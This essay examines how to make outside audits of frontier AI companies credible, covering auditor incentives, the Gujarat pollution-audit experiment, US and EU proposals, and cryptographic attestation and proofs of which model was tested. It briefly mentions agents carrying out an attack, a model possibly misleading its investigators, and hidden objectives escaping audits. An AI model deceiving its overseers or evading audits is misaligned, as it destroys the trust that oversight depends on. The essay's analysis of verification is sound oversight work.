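On LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call the report independent under these terms, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Another thought the report was much better than having only the company's account. The report is good evidence about what the agents did on the main message board from 8 to 13 July, since the investigators worked from raw records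 and tested how complete those records were. It gives readers very little basis for judging OpenAI's conduct before or after the attack.

### What the AI companies want from assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, is more cautious than Brundage and colleagues. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three roles for outsiders: confirming a company's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, examining the same claim with their own methods, and providing expertise or staff that the company lacks.

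As with open evaluations, a sceptic gains most when assessors choose their own methods. Checking a company's own findings is still useful for catching mistakes and overstated conclusions, as METR's review of the Anthropic survey did. Outsiders who only supply extra expertise may make a system safer, but they help produce the company's evidence rather than check it.

According to the Forum, outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work and cannot replace it, because the company's own staff know its systems best. Brundage and colleagues don't propose to replace that work either, but they disagree with the Forum about who decides when an assessment takes place and how far it goes. The Forum describes companies bringing in assessors where the companies consider it appropriate, and choosing the timing and depth they expect to be most informative. Brundage and colleagues want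 every frontier developer to undergo audits, on standard terms that limit the developer's influence over the result.

The Forum also raises practical objections. Few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and their results are hard to compare without common technical standards. Repeating a full set of tests is expensive and may expose trade secrets. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping audits voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues also report a shortage of standards and qualified auditors. They conclude instead that companies, governments and funders should build up the profession quickly.

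### Reading an audit without seeing the evidence

If an auditor publishes only "we agree that the risk is low", readers cannot tell how long the auditor worked or what the company refused to show. They have to judge the auditor by its interests and track record, as Goldman describes novices judging experts.

Readers may also not know how many audits took place. In the first section's example, an endorsement from an auditor who would endorse 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones raised the reader's confidence in the claim from 61% to 88%. Suppose the company had secretly hired three such auditors, whose mistakes were unrelated, and published only a favourable report. The chance that a false claim would get at least one endorsement would rise from 20% to about 49%, and the reader's confidence should rise only to about 76%.

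Announcing every audit when it begins would make it much harder to hide one later. Anthropic let METR announce its review of the report on automated research while the review was still under way. If Anthropic had then used its veto, people could have asked what had happened to the review.

Redactions are less of a problem when the auditor has seen the missing text and says whether it matters. In the Hugging Face report, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report explicitly notes. Where OpenAI would not allow a quotation, the investigators often paraphrased it and marked the paraphrase. Readers must still trust METR's judgment of what is important. In the four-company exercise, for example, the companies removed some details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark each removal because it did not consider them highly relevant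 to its conclusions about risk.

A statement of limits helps readers see which claims nobody outside the company has checked. On the day METR published its Hugging Face report, OpenAI released its own technical report, claiming that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators had not confirmed this, though readers might assume they had. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. They thought it likely that one kind of safeguard would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test it.

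When an auditor publicly disagrees with a company, readers learn something about the auditor. METR's criticism of the Anthropic survey shows that it will sometimes reject a company's evidence in public, even when the company could have stopped it from doing so. If such criticism persuaded the reader in the example that an auditor endorses 10% of false claims rather than 20%, the auditor's endorsement should raise the reader's confidence from 61% to about 93%. One mild dissent cannot justify so large a change, particularly since METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and admits it has withheld some unflattering claims about companies in other work.

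Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat it. The Hugging Face investigation would be a good one to repeat. OpenAI could let a second team, chosen by its critics, search the same transcripts using another company's model. If that team reached the same conclusions, sceptics would have less reason to worry that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled the first team. Both teams would still depend on the records OpenAI gave them.

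## Who chooses, pays and oversees the auditor

OpenAI chose whom to invite to investigate the Hugging Face attack and gave the investigators free computing. A reader who distrusts OpenAI cannot tell whether they would have reached the same conclusions under another arrangement. Laws and proposals from 2026 would require outside audits of the largest AI developers, but most would let each company choose its own auditor.

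### How choice and payment distort findings

An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to go easy on it. Let V be the profit the auditor expects from the client in future, q the chance that a bad report would lose the client, d the chance that someone would expose a falsely favourable report, and L what exposure would cost the auditor. Honesty then pays only if:

d × L > q × V

Suppose the client is worth $5 million to the auditor, and an honest, unfavorable report would lose the auditor that client half the time. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor $2.5 million on average. If a false report had a 5% chance of exposure, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $50 million to outweigh that loss. At a 20% chance, the threshold would fall to $12.5 million.

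Few auditors make this calculation deliberately, but they can be biased without doing so. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Bazerman and colleagues suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

The choice of auditor can distort the result even if every auditor is honest, because some are more lenient than others. In the earlier example, a reader who had heard only the company's claim was 61% confident in it. Suppose five auditors would each endorse 90% of true claims, but four would endorse 15% of false ones and the fifth would endorse 60%. An endorsement from an auditor drawn at random should raise the reader's confidence to about 86%. If the company picked the most lenient auditor, its endorsement should raise the reader's confidence only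 to about 70%.

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually chooses and pays the agency. Before the financial crisis of 2008, agencies gave top grades to many securities built from risky mortgages, which then collapsed. Duflo and colleagues describe two later studies of the agencies. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The size of the gap predicted later downgrades, so the agency apparently had better information than its ratings reflected. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, so other differences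 between the teams or agencies may explain part of the gaps.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that different arrangements produce more honest audits comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. From 1996, the state's most polluting plants needed a yearly environmental audit, and each hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

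Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
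- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

The researchers also had the colleges check some plants under the old system, without the auditors expecting it. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. If plants had been running just under the limit to save money, both sets of readings would have clustered there, so the auditors must have made up many of their numbers.

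Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The reforms cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting better auditors.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the comparison group's. Most of the fall came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and so was the rise in the share of readings within the limits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the overall fall look larger, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme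 readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, gives a 28% fall for air and water combined, which hides the weaker result for air.

An honest audit gives a company little reason to change if a bad result carries no penalty. The dirtiest plants had good reason to respond because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

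Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised that step. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to auditors despite the repeat readings.

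Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the regulator nor the auditors have any say in who audits whom. J-PAL reports this as a success but gives no measurement of how well the statewide system works.

An AI regulator could copy the experiment's repeat readings by having a second team rerun a randomly chosen fifth of an auditor's tests. This would suit claims about rates, such as how often the painkiller chatbot gives dangerous advice. It would be less useful for claims that something is absent, because two honest teams could both miss a hidden objective. Assigning auditors by lottery also requires enough auditors to choose from. The experiment's sample included 42 audit firms in the first year, far more than the number of groups that now examine frontier AI models in depth.

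### Ways to appoint and oversee an auditor

Every arrangement leaves some opportunity for influence. The table shows who could influence each arrangement and what each offers a person who distrusts government.

| Arrangement | Who could bend it | What someone who distrusts government gains |
|---|---|---|
| The company hires any auditor it likes | The company, by hiring a lenient auditor or dropping a strict one | Freedom from government influence, but not from the company's |
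| The company hires from a government-licensed list | The company, in the same way, and officials who favour allies or threaten critics | Little from the licence, but perhaps a lot from duties that come with it |
| A government body tests the model | Ministers, staff who hope for jobs in the industry, and companies that control access | Very little, unless others can repeat the tests |
| A board oversees private auditors | The audit firms, if the board relies on their expertise, and whoever appoints the board | A check on the auditors, if they trust the people who appoint it |
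| An insurer inspects the company | A company that shops for undemanding cover | The judgement of someone who loses money by being wrong |
| A lottery picks the auditor | Whoever decides which auditors enter the draw | A choice that officials cannot steer, if the pool includes auditors they accept |
| Opposing camps approve the auditor | Whoever decides which camps count, or a camp that blocks every candidate | A veto, or an auditor of their own |

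An independent verification organisation is a private body that government licenses to check AI systems against safety outcomes the government sets. Fathom, the leading advocate of the idea, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that this arrangement separates those who build AI from those who test it and those who set the standards. In Fathom's version, companies volunteer for verification and earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI companies.

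*Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, an unsigned handout on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, predicts that such a market would produce a "race to the top". Companies would compete for a respected seal, and verifiers that lost their independence would lose their licences. But verifiers would also compete for the companies' business, and a strict one might lose customers. Under Gujarat's old system, the government certified auditors, but the plants chose and paid them, and false readings were widespread. The regulator could withdraw auditors' certificates but barely reviewed their reports.

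Under the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a private non-profit board decides who may audit public companies, and investigates and fines auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed. A similar board for AI could inspect an auditor's working papers, which the public never sees. But the SEC appoints the accounting board's members, so people who distrust the federal government might distrust the board too.

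Some researchers want governments to do the most sensitive auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine audit systems in high-risk industries, including aviation, finance and medical software. Public bodies tended to be more involved where information was sensitive, checking was expensive, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, public bodies help design audits, gather evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and public bodies only judge the auditors.

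Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could examine company governance and run black-box tests under public oversight. The study describes who audits in each industry but does not measure which systems work best. Following its advice would also require people who distrust government to rely on officials for the tests that outsiders are least able to repeat.

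An insurer has different incentives from an auditor hired by the company, because an insurer that underestimates a risk may have to pay for the damage. But its losses are capped at the policy limit. If a policy paid at most $1 billion and a disaster cost $100 billion, the insurer would bear 1% of the loss. It could also exclude the worst harms from the policy, and it has no particular reason to publish what it learns.

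A company's critics and supporters could each strike out auditors they reject, and a public lottery could choose among the rest. If both sides' rejections left no one, each side could name one auditor and both could publish their findings. Hiring two auditors would cost more, but a sceptic would no longer need to trust anyone picked by the company. Both auditors would still depend on the company for records.

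### What a government licence is worth to someone who distrusts government

A licence is evidence of quality only if the people who issue it can recognise good auditors and want to approve them. A reader who doubts either condition has no reason to trust a licensed auditor more than an unlicensed one. Licensing could even make matters worse, since an administration could revoke a licence to silence an auditor that embarrassed a favoured company.

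But a licensing law can also force companies to open their records and auditors to publish their methods, which no private group can do. A sceptic can benefit from both requirements without trusting the officials who enforce them, much as a defendant can benefit from a rule that makes prosecutors disclose evidence. Sharing the reports with rival officials would also help. A 2026 draft bill in Congress would let state attorneys general request every audit report on the large AI developers. Because the attorneys general come from both parties, a federal agency would find it harder to suppress a bad report about a company it favoured.

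### Proposals from Anthropic, OpenAI and Congress

Three plans appeared in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June. Two days later Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act in the House of Representatives. Anthropic (2026) also published its Advanced AI Framework that month. The table compares them with the law that Illinois has since adopted.

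| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Great American AI Act draft | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Regularly | Every year | Every six months | Every year from 2028 |
| Who picks the auditor | The company, though a lottery could do so in high-stakes cases | The company | The company, from a licensed list | The company |
| Government approval of auditors | Suggests exploring licences | Certification for technical assessors | Licences, which government can revoke | None |
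| What the auditor judges | The risks, and the company's own report on them | Compliance with safety rules | Compliance, and whether the company controls its risks adequately | Compliance with the law |

Anthropic's proposal borrows the most from the kind of reform tried in Gujarat. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, it suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also suggests paying them from a common industry fund. Both ideas are optional, but evaluators would be required to have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts of interest. They would publish their own reviews and could generally say what they liked, including about the company's conduct during the review, as long as they protected confidential information. That would be a clear improvement on the terms of METR's earlier reviews, which Anthropic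 could have vetoed.

OpenAI proposes that companies hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow the safety rules. Separately, organisations certified by CAISI, the federal testing body, would periodically assess the most capable developers, including their unreleased models. CAISI would also test the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. A government could therefore let models through untested, without changing the law, by leaving CAISI short of staff. The plan does not propose assigning auditors at random or paying them from a common fund.

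The draft Great American AI Act would make licensed verifiers central to federal policy. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, CAISI could revoke a verifier's licence for losing its independence or using obsolete methods. Verifiers would get access to company materials and report to CAISI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) adds that verifiers would have to describe the limits of each assessment and issue a supplementary report if new information undermined an earlier favourable finding. CAISI could also order extra audits, for example after a serious incident.

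A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to prosecutors, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The audit duty would expire after three years, and the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate AI development for the same period, possibly including the Illinois law. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

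Congress has not passed any of this. On 23 July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also includes independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

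### What the law already requires

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor must have no financial tie to the developer except its fee, which cannot depend on the result.

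These rules prevent a company from paying more for a good report, but they don't stop it from hiring someone else the following year, so the auditor's expected future profit, V in the formula above, still depends on pleasing the client. The audit also covers only whether the company has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. A company could pass by faithfully following a weak safety plan. Under the federal draft, verifiers would also judge whether the plan was good enough.

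California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither state requires an audit. Virginia has ordered a study of licensed verifiers.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could cause large-scale harm. The company chooses the evaluator. It may skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

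### Objections and replies

Better audits cost more. The flat fee in Gujarat was almost double the usual price because the usual price did not cover honest work. The federal draft would require audits only of AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. At $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range for their lowest level, an audit would cost such a developer about 0.1% of its revenue or less, so it could afford several a year. Government testing would cost taxpayers more, since Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff.

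The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve with money alone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup* objects that the audits and other requirements in OpenAI's plan rely on methods that don't yet exist. Anthropic admits that the evaluation field is immature, but would require each developer to engage at least one evaluator within six months of a law passing. OpenAI wants CAISI to give grants to new assessors and develop common standards. It also suggests using AI to carry out reviews. This could ease the shortage, but the public would have to rely on the AI system and whoever built it, as happened when OpenAI's own model analysed the Hugging Face transcripts.

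If lawmakers set deadlines before audit methods are ready, auditors may check whatever is easiest, such as whether a document exists. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies aim for the minimum standard when nothing rewards them for exceeding it. It proposes certificates based on how AI systems affect people in practice. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital investors in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. A credible certificate could help such investors. Certifying results works best for common harms, because a company can go years without a rare catastrophe even if its safeguards are poor.

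Legal protection for certified companies is more divisive. Supporters of voluntary verification want to give companies a reason to take part, and the Minnesota handout suggests that states could offer protection from lawsuits over harm. But that would weaken companies' legal liability, and in Anthropic's survey more Americans chose legal liability than independent watchdogs. Anthropic says that complying with a federal law should not in itself give a company immunity under state law. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", which does not rule out support for partial ones.

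The federal draft would protect verifiers from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Perhaps few organisations would accept the work if one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity would also reduce L, what a verifier loses if it is caught making a false report, and leave the loss of its licence or reputation as the main deterrent. Lawmakers could instead protect only verifiers that followed their published methods and reported their doubts, and exclude any that ignored clear evidence of danger.

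## Cryptographic proof of which model was tested and what the result was

Even an honest auditor picked by lottery could end up testing the wrong model. When a company runs the model on its own servers, the auditor sends in questions and gets back text that does not show which model wrote it. People who read the audit and then use the company's service can't tell whether the audited model is the one answering them. LMArena could compare Meta's customised Llama 4 Maverick with the ordinary version only because the ordinary version was public.

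Someone other than the company may be cheating. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service, which passes requests to other companies' models and could save money by secretly using a cheaper one. An attacker could also tamper with the answers. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) adds that a company might compress its model more than it advertises or cut answers short.

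Cryptographers can close much of this gap by linking a specific model to a specific test, its result, and the answers users later receive.

### Committing to a secret test

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that free software can compute in moments. The same file always has the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. As far as anyone knows, no computer could find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its hash.

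This lets people prove later that they had settled on something in advance, without showing it at the time. In the painkiller test, the university keeps its questions from the company until testing is over, so a sceptic might worry that it will replace some of them once it has seen the answers. To rule that out, the university could publish the hash of its question file on 1 March, run the test in April, and publish the file in June. Anyone could then compute the file's hash, and if it matches the one from March, the university didn't change the questions.

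A commitment can reveal the result it is meant to hide if that result is easy to guess. If the university published the hash of only a score between 0 and 100, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. The university can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and can reveal that number later with the rest of the file. A dishonest university could also publish hashes of 20 different tests in March and later reveal only the one whose results it liked. Readers can catch this only if they can see every hash the university published, including the ones it never explained.

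### Public records that nobody can quietly change

A transparency log is a public record where people can add entries but nobody can secretly alter or remove them. Web browsers already rely on such logs to help expose forged website certificates.

The software behind a typical log hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one top hash remains. Altering any entry would change the top hash. The operator can prove that a particular entry is in a log of about a million by supplying only 20 other hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. The checker combines these hashes with the entry and checks whether the result matches the top hash.

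An operator could still show one version of the log to journalists and another to a regulator, so outsiders have to compare the top hashes they receive. A company could also record the hash of its real model next to an invented score, and the log would preserve both. To confirm that the model produced the score, a checker needs evidence of what happened inside the computer that ran the test.

### An audit inside sealed hardware

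*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure that produces evidence of which model was tested and what the result was. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a computer whose contents the chip hides from the machine's owner. Phones already use TEEs for fingerprint and face recognition and to protect cryptographic keys (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of what software is running inside the TEE.

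An attestation helps only people who check it or rely on someone else to check it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the software's hash must match that of a version the checker already trusts, and the attestation must contain a random number the checker has just supplied. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation.

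The audit by Schnabl and colleagues goes as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the scoring program.
2. A TEE starts up from published software. It creates a fresh pair of keys, one for locking files and one for opening them, and publishes an attestation that includes the locking key.
3. The company checks the attestation, encrypts its model so that only the TEE can open it, and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the test.
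4. The TEE hashes the model and the test, runs the test, and produces a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the two hashes to the result, and the statement goes into a transparency log.
6. When the company later offers the model to users, it loads the model into another TEE, which fetches the logged statement and shuts down if the model's hash does not match.
7. A user sends an encrypted question and receives an answer with a signed statement linking the model, its test result, the question and the answer.

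The last statement could also let a user who gets a dangerous answer show a regulator that the audited model gave that answer and that the audit missed the problem.

Neither side has to show its secrets to the other, which removes a common reason for refusing an audit. The company never sees the questions, so it can't train on them. Only one overall result leaves the TEE, which limits what a dishonest auditor could leak about the model. The procedure could expose selective publication if the log also included the first attestation, which the TEE publishes before the model arrives. Readers could then count the audits that began but never produced a result.

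### What the sealed audit cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and used it to test Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, on 500 questions from each of three standard tests. For comparison, they ran the same model outside a TEE, on an ordinary processor and on a graphics chip, the hardware that normally runs AI models.

| | TEE | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
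| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The sealed run cost about 2.2 times as much as a run on the ordinary processor and 48 times as much as one on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues report a 21.7-fold overhead over graphics chips, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the graphics chip and leaves out the added cost of the TEE.

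At these rates, running the painkiller test (3,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each) in the TEE would cost $174 and take 19 days. On the graphics chip, it would cost less than $4 and take about four hours. A well-funded auditor could easily pay $174, but 19 days is most of the time evaluators usually get.

Sealing the hardware causes only a small part of the delay. The TEE was 10% slower than the ordinary processor, which was itself about a hundred times slower than the graphics chip. Some newer graphics chips can work as part of a TEE, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production version using them would cost about five times as much as normal. They have not built one, and at the time of their paper this hardware could not yet seal together the several graphics chips that the largest models need.

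The memory limits of the TEE also forced the researchers to compress the model by storing its numbers less precisely. In an optional step of their procedure, a TEE compresses the model and signs a statement that the small version came from the full one. The company could then sell the full model and cite the audit of the compressed one. But the signed statement proves only where the compressed model came from, and the two versions may behave differently. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 7.5 percentage points fewer questions correctly, though a shorter limit on text length may explain part of this. Its rate of toxic answers was close to the full model's (2.4% against 2.6%), but a sceptic should still prefer a test of the version on sale.

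A hash of the model's weights also leaves out the filters and hidden instructions used with the model. The painkiller chatbot could fail badly if someone deleted one line of its instructions, even though the weights and their hash stayed the same. The signed statement needs to cover the filters and instructions as well.

### The chip maker and the machine's owner

A reader who accepts an attestation has to trust the chip's maker instead of the AI company's account of the test. In the prototype, Amazon made the chip and owned the machines, and it has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Amazon's signature would do little to reassure people who distrust large technology companies in general, and those who distrust governments might worry that officials could pressure a chip maker into signing a false statement.

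Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each reader can rely on the maker they trust most. A false result would then go undetected only if it appeared on every maker's hardware. The drawback is weaker secrecy, because a single broken TEE would be enough to leak the model or the test.

Physical access is a more serious problem. Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken the attestation of current chips. Schnabl and colleagues had counted on sealed hardware to resist such attacks. A company that wants to fake a test result may well own the computers that run the test, so it would have the access it needs. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article by the technology consultancy noze, notes that attestation on Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

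When researchers find a weakness, checkers can stop accepting attestations from the affected software, but this won't identify forgeries already logged. A better safeguard is to run the audit in a building that the AI company does not control, with observers chosen by its critics. Sceptics would again have to trust people, but they may find it easier to trust a few guards and cameras than a company's entire account of its own test.

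In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use, including attestation. Commercial technology already existed for 15 of them, but Ansari found that this readiness depended on the operator's cooperation, and rated none of the 20 as adequate if the operator was a powerful state. Attestation is most convincing against mistakes, such as an audit report that names the wrong version, and against cheating by people without physical access to the hardware.

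### Services that offer attestation

Microsoft's Azure cloud has a service that runs language models inside TEEs. According to Bicakci, the service publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, supporting software and hidden instructions, and customers can verify the policy. If an auditor published the hashes of what it had tested, customers could compare them with the policy. Schnabl and colleagues cite Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI features on Apple devices, as another system whose software outsiders can inspect.

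Google and Amazon rent out the necessary hardware, but Ansari found in September 2026 that their main services for using AI models, Vertex AI and Bedrock, did not pass attestations on to customers. A business with skilled engineers could build an attested service on either cloud, but a business that only sends questions to a model through Vertex AI or Bedrock gets nothing it can check. Anthropic has published a technical design for running models in TEEs, but in November it still wrote that users could not check which model had answered them.

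Most of this technology exists to keep customers' data private. It could also prove that users get the model an auditor tested, but only if companies and auditors agree to connect the two.

### How a proof can replace the chip maker

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone did a computation correctly, without revealing anything else about the secret inputs. The company could produce the proof on any computer, even one built by a dishonest manufacturer, and a false proof would still fail the check.

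It may seem impossible to check a long calculation without repeating it, but there is a simple example. Language models spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company says that it multiplied A by B and got C:

A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (2 0 / 1 3), C = (4 6 / 10 13)

(The slash separates the rows.) A checker picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7, and treats them as a column r. Multiplying B by r gives 10 and 26, and multiplying A by that result gives 62 and 134. If C were right, multiplying C by r would give the same pair. It gives 62 and 141 instead, so the company made a mistake. The last number in C should be 12.

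The check saves no work with tables this small, but with 10,000 rows and columns it takes about 300 million multiplications, while the usual way of multiplying the tables takes about a trillion. If the checker draws each random number from two billion possibilities, a wrong table has at most a one in two billion chance of passing.

The checker in this example has to see both tables, but a company would not want to show its model's weights. In real systems, the company first uses hashes to commit to the weights and every intermediate result. The checker then asks for random combinations of these numbers, and the company mixes in other random numbers so that its answers reveal nothing about the weights. The software can derive the checker's random questions from the hashes, so that each proof doesn't need a live checker and the company still has to fix its numbers before it learns the questions.

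### Proving times

Until recently, these proofs were too slow for models that people use. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026*, by a researcher who gave a talk in May, puts the usual overhead at more than 1,000 times the computation needed to run the model normally. It also reports that the time to prove one token from GPT-2, a small 2019 model, fell from 3,600 seconds to 1.5 in three years. In April, Bicakci still considered proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters, but in November two teams published proofs for models of that size and larger.

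Anthropic built one of the two systems, FlashProve, with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. Solberg, of the company MoonMath.ai, built the other system, Sable. The table below compares them with two earlier systems, zkLLM and the one described in *zkGPT*. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a proving time for zkLLM.

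| System | Model | Time to produce a proof | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | Under 25 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | Yes |

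The times come from different hardware and different lengths of text, so they are a better guide to the direction of progress than to how the systems rank. Proofs are still slow on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports times of 104 to 526 seconds for 16 tokens from three sizes of GPT-2.

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster, at about 110 tokens a second on a single H100, but it still needs 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model normally. Sable needs 41 to 50 times as much as a normal run, at a cost of about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

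At FlashProve's speed, one chip could prove all 3,000 conversations in the painkiller test in less than eight hours, for a model 50 times the size of the one in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype. The proofs would fill about 56 gigabytes. A university could check each proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary computer, or all of them in about 14 hours, without seeing the model.

A start-up called Attestable reports a speed of 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. But noze points out that the launch post doesn't name the proof system or include a security analysis, so outsiders can't assess whether the start-up's proofs are sound.

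*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method with a weaker guarantee. The company commits to every intermediate number in a calculation, then reveals only those along a sampled path through the model. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12 milliseconds. But each check covers only a small part of the calculation, so it could miss a small change. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights, so the method may suit an open model better than a secret one.

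### What the proofs cover

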